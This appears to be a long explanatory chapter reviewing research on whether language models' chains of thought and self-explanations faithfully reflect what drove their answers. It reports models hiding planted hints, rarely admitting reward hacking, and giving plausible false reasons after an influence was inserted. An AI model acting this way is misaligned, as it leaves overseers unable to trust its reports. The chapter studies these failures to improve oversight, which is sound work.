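The most common test plants a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
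2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, keep the case, because the hint probably changed the answer. Discard the rest.
4. Count how many explanations in the remaining cases mention the hint.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They found that hints such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models even when their chains of thought never mentioned the hints. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so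 a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

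These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor hint, a language model acting as judge found that 53.9% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint's influence, but a search for words such as "professor" and "expert" found at least one in the chain of thought or the answer about 98% of the time. The word search would also count a model that mentions the professor's view but then presents C as the result of its own working, without admitting that the hint influenced it.

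The word search comes from a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), which looked for hint-related words in both the chain of thought and the visible answer that followed it. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither place in 11.8%. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained such a word, although 93% of its chains of thought did. For Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 19.6% of cases.

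Someone who reads only the answers will therefore miss many influences that the chain of thought reveals. It is less clear that the models were hiding anything. Answers to exam questions normally leave out most of the working, and the chain of thought, being longer, is more likely to contain a word like "pattern" or "source" for an unrelated reason. The paper also counted every case in which the model chose the hinted wrong answer, probably including some in which it would have made that mistake without the hint.

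### What silence is worth

An overseer reading a chain of thought doesn't know whether there was a hint, and wants to know how reassured to be when the chain of thought doesn't mention one. Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 of 200 answers, admits it in 25% of those cases, and never claims to have used a hint when it didn't. The overseer will see 25 admissions, all true, and 175 answers that don't mention a hint. Of those 175, 75 (43%) used one.

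The model is 0.75 times as likely to leave a hint unmentioned when it used the hint as when it didn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 1.00). Its silence therefore lowers an overseer's estimate that it used the hint only from 50% to about 43%. An admission proves that the model used the hint, but only because this model never admits to using a hint it didn't use.

Now suppose the model also admits to using a hint in five of the 100 cases where it didn't. Only 25 of its 30 admissions are then true, so an admission raises the probability of hint use to 83% instead of 100%. If false admissions were as common as true ones, the overseer would learn nothing from either an admission or silence.

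| Admits a hint it used | Admits a hint it did not use | Chance it used a hint, if silent | Chance it used a hint, if it admits one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| 25% | 5% | 44% | 83% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 49% | 100% |

The fourth row is close to the result for the best model in Young's study, and the last row is close to the results for the reward hacks. Silence can therefore be good evidence or almost none, depending on the model and the kind of influence. An overseer who uses a rate measured on exam questions to interpret silence about a reward hack could be badly misled.

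We can learn little about false admissions from planted-hint studies because they discard the cases in which the hint had no effect. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a rare check for false admissions. When told to look for hints and report them, models reported a hint in about 88% of trials that contained one and in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. At those rates, a report would raise the probability that a hint was present from 50% to only 56%.

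The true rate of false reports may be lower than 68.2%. Mehta's software counted any response containing a term such as "hint" or "notice" as a report, so it may have counted "I see no hints". But such an error would not make the instruction a reliable test, because the 88% figure came from the same software.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that planted-hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves a vast number of numerical operations, and any explanation in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought could therefore describe real steps towards the answer but omit the hint that led to them.

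They tested this mainly on three small models. First they took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced each with three dots. The answer then changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% in one, so those chains of thought had helped to produce the answers.

They also ran each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint, counting only runs that ended in the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the chance with 16 chains of thought was almost 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting, such as a black square beside the suggested option, adding more chains of thought made little difference.

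The objection is fair about what "faithful" means, but it is little help to someone assigning responsibility. If the professor's note changed the answer, preventing a repeat requires removing the note, and an account of the intermediate steps won't lead anyone to it. Rerunning the model can help find omitted influences, but it also produces more false alarms. If a model wrongly mentions an influence in 5% of runs, there is a 56% chance that it will do so at least once in 16 runs.

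The title of Zaman and Srivastava's paper is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), which had already appeared in an earlier version. Their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not to treat them as sufficient explanations without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful.

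### Asking the model afterwards

Investigators often have to rely on asking the model a follow-up question, and the results for chains of thought don't show how well that works. Hao, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026). They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. The reason was hatred of humans in one version and something milder in the other, for example that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name.

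Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of ordinary lists. After the insertion, it appeared in 8% to 26% of lists when the reason was hateful and 7% to 44% when the reason was mild. The researchers then asked why the model hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Gave the hateful reason | Gave the mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
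| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models usually gave a respectable explanation, such as representing a range of fields, instead of the inserted reason. A reader who saw only the list and this explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

Some of the percentages may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 runs with an inserted reason. If they asked every time, many of the questions to DeepSeek-R1 made no sense, because 44% of its lists in the mild condition still included the item. DeepSeek-R1's rate among the lists that omitted the item could then be as high as 63%. The same correction hardly changes the results for the hateful reason.

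To count as disclosure, a reply also had to present the inserted reason as part of the model's own decision. A model that correctly dismissed the outburst as text it had not written would have failed. Even so, all three models gave the mild reason several times as often as the hateful one. Similarly, the mock prosecutors cited a juror's articles much more readily than his race. This suggests that an overseer should expect the worst reasons to be disclosed least often.

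Mehta's results seem to show the opposite. In 1,908 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, only 20.7% of responses mentioned the planted hint unprompted. When Mehta then asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning, 99.4% of replies acknowledged noticing them. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints all along and chosen not to report them.

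That conclusion goes too far, because the hint was still in the conversation when the second question arrived and a model could find it by rereading. Its reply shows that it could find the hint when told to look, but doesn't establish what role the hint had played earlier. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have prompted the admissions. The 20.7% also isn't comparable with Young's rates, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. Across the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer in only about 22% of trials.

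The 99.4% also conflicts with another part of the paper, which lists 317 trials in which a model followed the hint, didn't mention it and then denied noticing it. The reported admission rates imply at most about 33 denials of any kind. Until someone resolves this conflict, the figure is weak evidence.

Still, the two studies differ enough that their answers would differ even if both were flawless. Hao and colleagues asked an open "why", which any sensible reason will satisfy, and the true reason was often shameful. Mehta named the suspected influence and asked the model to confirm it, which makes it easy to say "yes" whether or not that is true. Investigators can learn from both questions, but to interpret a "yes" to the second, they need a control that asks the same question after a transcript with no hint.

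### Predicting the next answer

Another problem with planted hints is that they work only on models that are swayed by them. As developers train models to ignore a professor's wrong suggestion, fewer cases pass the third step of the test, and the remaining cases become less typical of the model's ordinary decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer in a similar case.

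Suppose a model reads a patient's details, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the details and the prediction. It then reads about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, and guesses what the first model will say. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

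NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is about 35%. NSG would be 100% if predictors with explanations were always right, and negative if explanations made them less accurate.

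Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most of the datasets contain real records on subjects such as diabetes and income, and one consists of moral dilemmas. The models gave each explanation in the same output as the answer, sometimes before it and sometimes after. Averaged over five predictors, NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. So these explanations contain information about how models will behave, which planted-hint tests could not have shown.

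To see how much of that information comes from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues applied something like Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a person's account should beat an outsider's guess. They replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

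Another model's explanation therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of a model's own. The remaining advantage of self-explanation is small but hard to dismiss, since it held even when the other model was stronger. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate chain of thought that could explain it. People in the experiment on choosing homes had a larger advantage over their observers, although the two studies measured it too differently to compare directly.

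Much of the shared benefit may have little to do with the particular model. Without an explanation, predictors tended to expect too many changes, wrongly predicting a different answer in 17% to 39% of cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%, and almost any sensible explanation might have done the same. The two strongest predictors were already right more often without explanations. They gained only about five percentage points from them, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, so a capable overseer may gain less than the headline figures suggest.

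### When the explanation points the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the highest rate, 15.1%, while the leading models were mostly between 6% and 8%. The label is a little harsh, because it also covers cases where the predictors would have guessed wrong without the explanation. Some of the cases were probably just hard to predict.

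In a more troubling example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

A principle against active measures favours going straight in both versions, so it can't explain why the decisions differed. The likely cause is the sex of the victims, because nothing else in the scenario changed. Rerunning both versions many times would rule out chance. As in the construction-job experiment, we can detect the double standard only by comparing the two decisions.

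Moral dilemmas were the hardest subject overall, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For one Gemma 3 model, NSG on the dilemmas was −30%, so an overseer would have predicted its choices better without reading its reasons. When the models predicted people's incomes, a change in the person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but a change in race, sex or age did not. The misleading explanations therefore didn't mainly hide social bias. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used complicated but legitimate information.

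Mayne and colleagues also compared these explanations with chains of thought, using the Qwen 3 models, whose full chains of thought were available. The explanations were consistently better for prediction. Young, by contrast, found that chains of thought revealed more about planted hints than the answers did. Length may account for both results. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the chains of thought were more likely to mention any given influence, but the predictor had to work out which of the things mentioned had mattered. On this evidence, an overseer should read the chain of thought to look for an improper influence, but may do better with the explanation to learn the main criteria.

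### Asking what would have changed the answer

A person refused a loan might ask how much more she would have had to earn to get it. Models can answer this kind of question about their own decisions, and unlike most explanations, the answer can be tested by anyone who gives the model the altered case. A good answer should be valid, meaning that the change really would alter the decision, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would do. If an income of $41,000 would have been enough, "you would have needed a million dollars" is valid but too far from minimal to be useful.

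In an earlier study that Mayne led, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models struggled to meet both requirements at once. Without further instructions, they gave changes that were valid but trivially large. The task requires models to predict their own response to the altered case, but they did not try to, and telling them to do so did not significantly improve the results. The models gave these answers after making their decisions, so the study bears directly on what an investigator would get by asking a model what it would have done differently.

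Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more encouraging results for larger models. They tested ten open models from two older families, with about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, then edited it as little as possible to reverse its own classification. The researchers then had the model classify the edited text without seeing the earlier steps. The share of edits that reversed the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

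This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review would change almost any reader's classification, so a model could succeed by knowing how reviews work in general. A fair test would compare its edits with those of another model, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations. The results also do not contradict the 2025 study on minimality, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived and did not check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

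Their most useful finding for investigators is that asking the model for a rationale first made its explanations more plausible but less faithful. When the model had to identify the evidence behind its classification before editing that evidence, its edits were smaller and agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the classification less often.

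### Comparing the words that mattered

Researchers can also test an explanation without reading it. They estimate which words in the question most influenced the model's answer and which most influenced its explanation, then compare the rankings. If the word "sails" strongly influenced the answer to a question about boats but hardly affected the explanation, the answer and the explanation probably came from different processes.

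Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, did this with their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which covers more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers and 428,000 explanations. Two small versions of Meta's Llama answered first and explained afterwards. One method of estimating influence, LIME, hides different combinations of words and records how the probability of the output changes. With LIME, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11 to 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

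Explanations of the same answer also varied widely. On one dataset, the larger model's worst explanation out of five had an average correlation of 0.05, and its best had 0.32. An investigator who asks only once gets one of the five more or less at random. The correlations were about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so a model that answers accurately doesn't necessarily give good explanations.

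The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. An explanation is many sentences long and may need words that the answer didn't, so even a perfectly honest one would score below 1. A second method of estimating influence, using the model's internal gradients, gave average correlations of about 0.39 to 0.46 for the same kind of explanations. Admoni and colleagues found that training could raise the agreement measured by one method without raising it on the other. The two methods evidently measure different things, and nobody knows which more accurately reflects what caused the answer.

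### Do the tests themselves hold up?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their July 2026 position paper that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. Among other problems, they point out that randomness, sensitivity to wording and unnatural inputs can spoil a counterfactual test. They add that many tests assume each part of an input contributes separately to the answer, which isn't true of language models.

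Randomness is a problem for any test that relies on single runs, but researchers can measure it. Hao and colleagues ran each question 100 times under each condition, and ordinary variation would not explain Einstein's drop from nearly every list to a small minority of them. Mayne and colleagues reran two models to find out how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. That predictor would reach an NSG of 78% for one model and 91% for the other, compared with about 35% for real explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall from 100% in the first case and a seventh in the second.

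Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem for studies that plant hints, because any added sentence might change an answer. But random changes wouldn't favour the hinted option over the other wrong ones. In Young's companion study, about 30% of responses gave the hinted wrong answer. If the other two wrong options had each drawn as many, the models would have been right only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The hints clearly influenced answers in general. As with the word pairs and Tide, that doesn't prove that a hint caused every answer the researchers counted. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would show how many answers would have changed anyway.

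Some results should be discounted more than others because their inputs are unnatural. No model is likely to write "I HATE HUMAN" in the middle of a list of scientists, so the hateful condition is better evidence of how models handle a bizarre thought than of how they handle one of their own. Most of the cases in the NSG study came from real records and could differ in two details at once, which avoids both the odd text and the assumption that details act separately. Even in that study, Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the test.

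Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can alter the decision. In one of Mehta's experiments, for example, the share of trials in which models followed a wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2% when they were told to look for hints and report them, though the questions may not have been equally hard in the two conditions. One advantage of asking afterwards, rather than giving a standing instruction to disclose, is that the question can't change a decision already made.

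These objections are mostly arguments for better controls. They also don't directly address NSG, because the position paper sets predictive tests aside in a footnote. The paper recommends judging explanations by whether they help people act, but it also accepts that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so someone still has to test for faithfulness.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) raises the deeper objection that such tests compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine its inner workings. A contradiction between outputs can still refute an explanation, as it did when GPT-5.2 swerved, but agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct. If an agent deletes files because they are old, and nearly all the old files are duplicates, the explanation "it was a duplicate"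 will predict most of its deletions but give the wrong cause. A counterfactual test would distinguish age from duplication only if the tester had thought of age as a possible cause.

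## Comparing what models say with what happens inside them

Researchers with access to a running model can also look at what it computed, then compare that with its explanation.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The individual numbers mean little, but patterns across the list often correspond to something recognisable, such as bread, capital letters or the Russian language.

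To find the pattern for capital letters, researchers can run a model on text in capitals and on ordinary text, then subtract one set of activations from the other. They can then look for the pattern while the model does something else. They can also run a counterfactual test by keeping the text the same, adding the pattern to the activations or suppressing it, and letting the model continue. If the answer changes, and unrelated patterns don't have the same effect, the pattern helped to produce the answer.

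### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, worked out 36 + 59. It used two main paths in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at "near 92".
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. Like a memorised table, it matched a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 with an answer ending in 5.

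The model then combined the two results, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit pattern also appeared when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to have calculated the year of publication by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the pattern helps determine the last digit.

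The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model hadn't used it. The researchers point out that a model learns to add in one way and to explain addition in another. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe how people add.

The reply fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often explain themselves as an outsider would, since anyone who had never seen inside the model would have guessed the same method. The wrong explanation does no harm while the sums are right. But if the model had answered 85, an engineer who believed its explanation would have looked for a forgotten carry, when the fault might have been in the rough estimate.

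This is a single example from an older model, and "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a method the listener could follow. People can't say how they know that 6 + 9 is 15 either. In another example from the same study, the model's explanation matched what happened inside it. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, explaining that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" wasn't in the question, but the model's internal pattern for it was active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

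People put diagnoses into words, but no method they teach includes the step "near 92". People have access to only a small fraction of their own brain activity, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in a language model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the result: the model can report only what lies in a limited part of its activations, within a band of middle layers. If the rough estimate never enters that part, even an honest model couldn't report it.

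Researchers have begun to turn this comparison into a general test. One method identifies the main concepts in a model's written explanation and checks whether they influence the prediction inside the model. The explanation about preeclampsia should pass this test, and the one about carrying should fail. But the method starts from the concepts an explanation mentions, so an explanation could still do well if it named a real but minor influence and left out the main one.

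### Skills that models can't describe

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add from an enormous and mostly unknown mixture of text. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes an experiment in which the researchers chose the skills themselves. They trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing out any working:

- Sort a list of numbers into increasing order.
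- Look up two Greek letters in a table of numbers, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and look up the result in a table of colours. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, and both tables changed every time.
- Play an invented game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece can capture only when it moves from a "hot" square.
- Solve chess puzzles.

The models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the invented game did not improve to match. They made up rules, for example that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot. They could usually explain the sorting task, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because they could see the sorted list and increasing order is the obvious guess.

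In a variant of the colour task, the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, and the models often stated the rule correctly. But they had guessed addition about as often before any training, so their correct answers were not evidence of insight into what they had learned.

The researchers expected the models to explain the invented game better if they could write out their reasoning while learning it. Both models learned to play this way, but neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama gave false rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept saying that it didn't know them. An investigator would much prefer gpt-oss-20b's answer, although it was also wrong in a sense, since the model was playing by the rules.

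The training was narrow, and the models often did noticeably worse when a task changed slightly, so they may never have learned a rule that anyone could put into words. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to discuss chess at all. Larger models with broader training might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a skill without learning to explain it correctly, and that it may then give a false explanation.

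### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Other experiments have found that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of the answer it would give if asked to complete a certain sentence. The researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the sentence in a separate conversation.

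Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour and a second model on 30,000 facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of question. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so neither model was simply the better predictor.

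When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions about its own behaviour partly changed too. They matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the researchers had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by silently working out its answer and then reading off the second character. If so, it can find out what it would do, which is different from knowing why it did something. The models couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The task closest to the planted hints was predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and on it they had no advantage over an outside model. Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of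 the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report a state they are in at the time. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is the pattern for dust.
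2. Tell the model that a researcher may insert a "thought" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. On some trials, add the pattern for dust to the activations. On others, add nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the model both reported an inserted thought and named it correctly before otherwise mentioning the word. Without that last condition, the model could have succeeded by noticing that it kept writing about dust, for example, and working out the reason from its own text, as any reader could.

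Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It never reported an inserted thought in the 100 trials where the researchers inserted nothing. The inserted patterns also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, where the inserted concept was the ocean, the model denied that it had detected anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

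In this setting, a correct report from the model is fairly strong evidence that someone inserted a concept. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio is at least about 7 (0.20 ÷ 0.03). The lack of a report is weak evidence that no one inserted a concept, with a ratio of about 0.8. It would lower the probability of an insertion from 50% to only about 44%. Silence is about equally weak evidence when a model admits a quarter of planted hints.

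An investigator who didn't know what to look for would learn even less. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered "yes" 20% of the time without an inserted concept and 42% of the time with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the concept.

Another experiment is closer to an inquiry into a past action. The researchers gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then wrote the model's reply themselves, for example "bread". When they asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", it usually said it was an accident. But if they had inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activations while it read the original sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word. Inserting the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect, and neither did inserting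 the one for "bread" after the reply.

So the model's answer about whether it meant to say the word depended partly on real access to its earlier internal state, which an outside reader can't see. But when it accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually turned down. An investigator might therefore give some weight to the claim "I meant to do that" but very little to the reason given for it.

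### What the later experiments add

Several studies in 2026 repeated the insertion experiment on models that anyone can download. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models ten labelled words, inserted a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used models that read images as well as text. To succeed, a model had to name the inserted concept as a thought without claiming to have seen it in the picture.

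| Study | Model | Correct report when researchers inserted a concept | Report when they inserted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Zou and colleagues | Three open models | 44% to 66% (guessing would give 10%) | 11% to 37% of trials |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma-3-27B | 33% for concepts not used to tune the test | 3 of 972 trials |

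The models tested on ten positions had to give a position but not name the concept, and Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. Their higher success rates therefore don't mean that they know themselves better than Claude does. The false alarms also depended heavily on the order of the digits used as labels. One model wrongly reported an insertion in 30% of trials without one when the digits were in order and in 87% when they were shuffled.

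Detecting an insertion and naming it seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something had happened without knowing what. The models then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". In an investigation, a model might similarly report correctly that something odd had influenced its behaviour, but misidentify what it was.

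Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect an internal change or only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these trials as inserted thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to its activations.

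Random patterns of the same size worked much less well in both Lindsey's experiments and those of Zou and colleagues, so the models are not simply reacting to the size of the disturbance. Singh and colleagues claim only that this test can't establish that models have self-knowledge, not that models lack it. Their result is still a serious limitation for accountability, because someone investigating an agent's strange behaviour wants to know whether the cause was a document it read or something in the model itself, and these models couldn't tell.

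Evidence also suggests that models detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that some parts of the network promote "no" as the default answer, and that other parts, which respond to the disturbance, have to suppress them before the model can answer "yes". Removing the internal patterns that lead a model to refuse requests improved detection by 53% with hardly any more false alarms, and training a small addition to the activations improved it by 75%. Zou and colleagues similarly made a model answer "none" while information about the correct position was still available inside it. A model that says it noticed nothing may therefore be repeating a trained habit rather than reporting what happened inside it.

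### Turning activations into paragraphs

If a model's own reports are this patchy, an investigator would rather read its activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

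1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The idea is that a description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

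FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 means a reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The tools for the three Claude models in the study reached values between 0.6 and 0.8. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve along with the reconstructions.

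This score does not reward the verbaliser for writing truthful or even readable descriptions. The two models could develop a private code, so to test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

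The researchers also tested descriptions by changing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The tool's description at the end of that line indicated that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the poem with a mouse or a house. This is good evidence that the description captured a real plan, although some of the new endings were garbled.

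In other cases, the researchers could check the tool against a separate source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Asking the model why it had switched to Russian would probably not have led them to these examples, because the cause was in its training, not in the conversation.

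### Confabulation in the readout

The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about a text's general theme were true more often than its claims about details such as names and quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training of the same kind probably won't remove them.

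The verbaliser could produce false details because it is a language model and can add whatever would plausibly accompany the information it has found. Before its main training, it also learns to imitate another Claude model's imagined summaries of what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. A false detail may not hurt the reconstruction much if the theme is right. Deleting false claims damaged the reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

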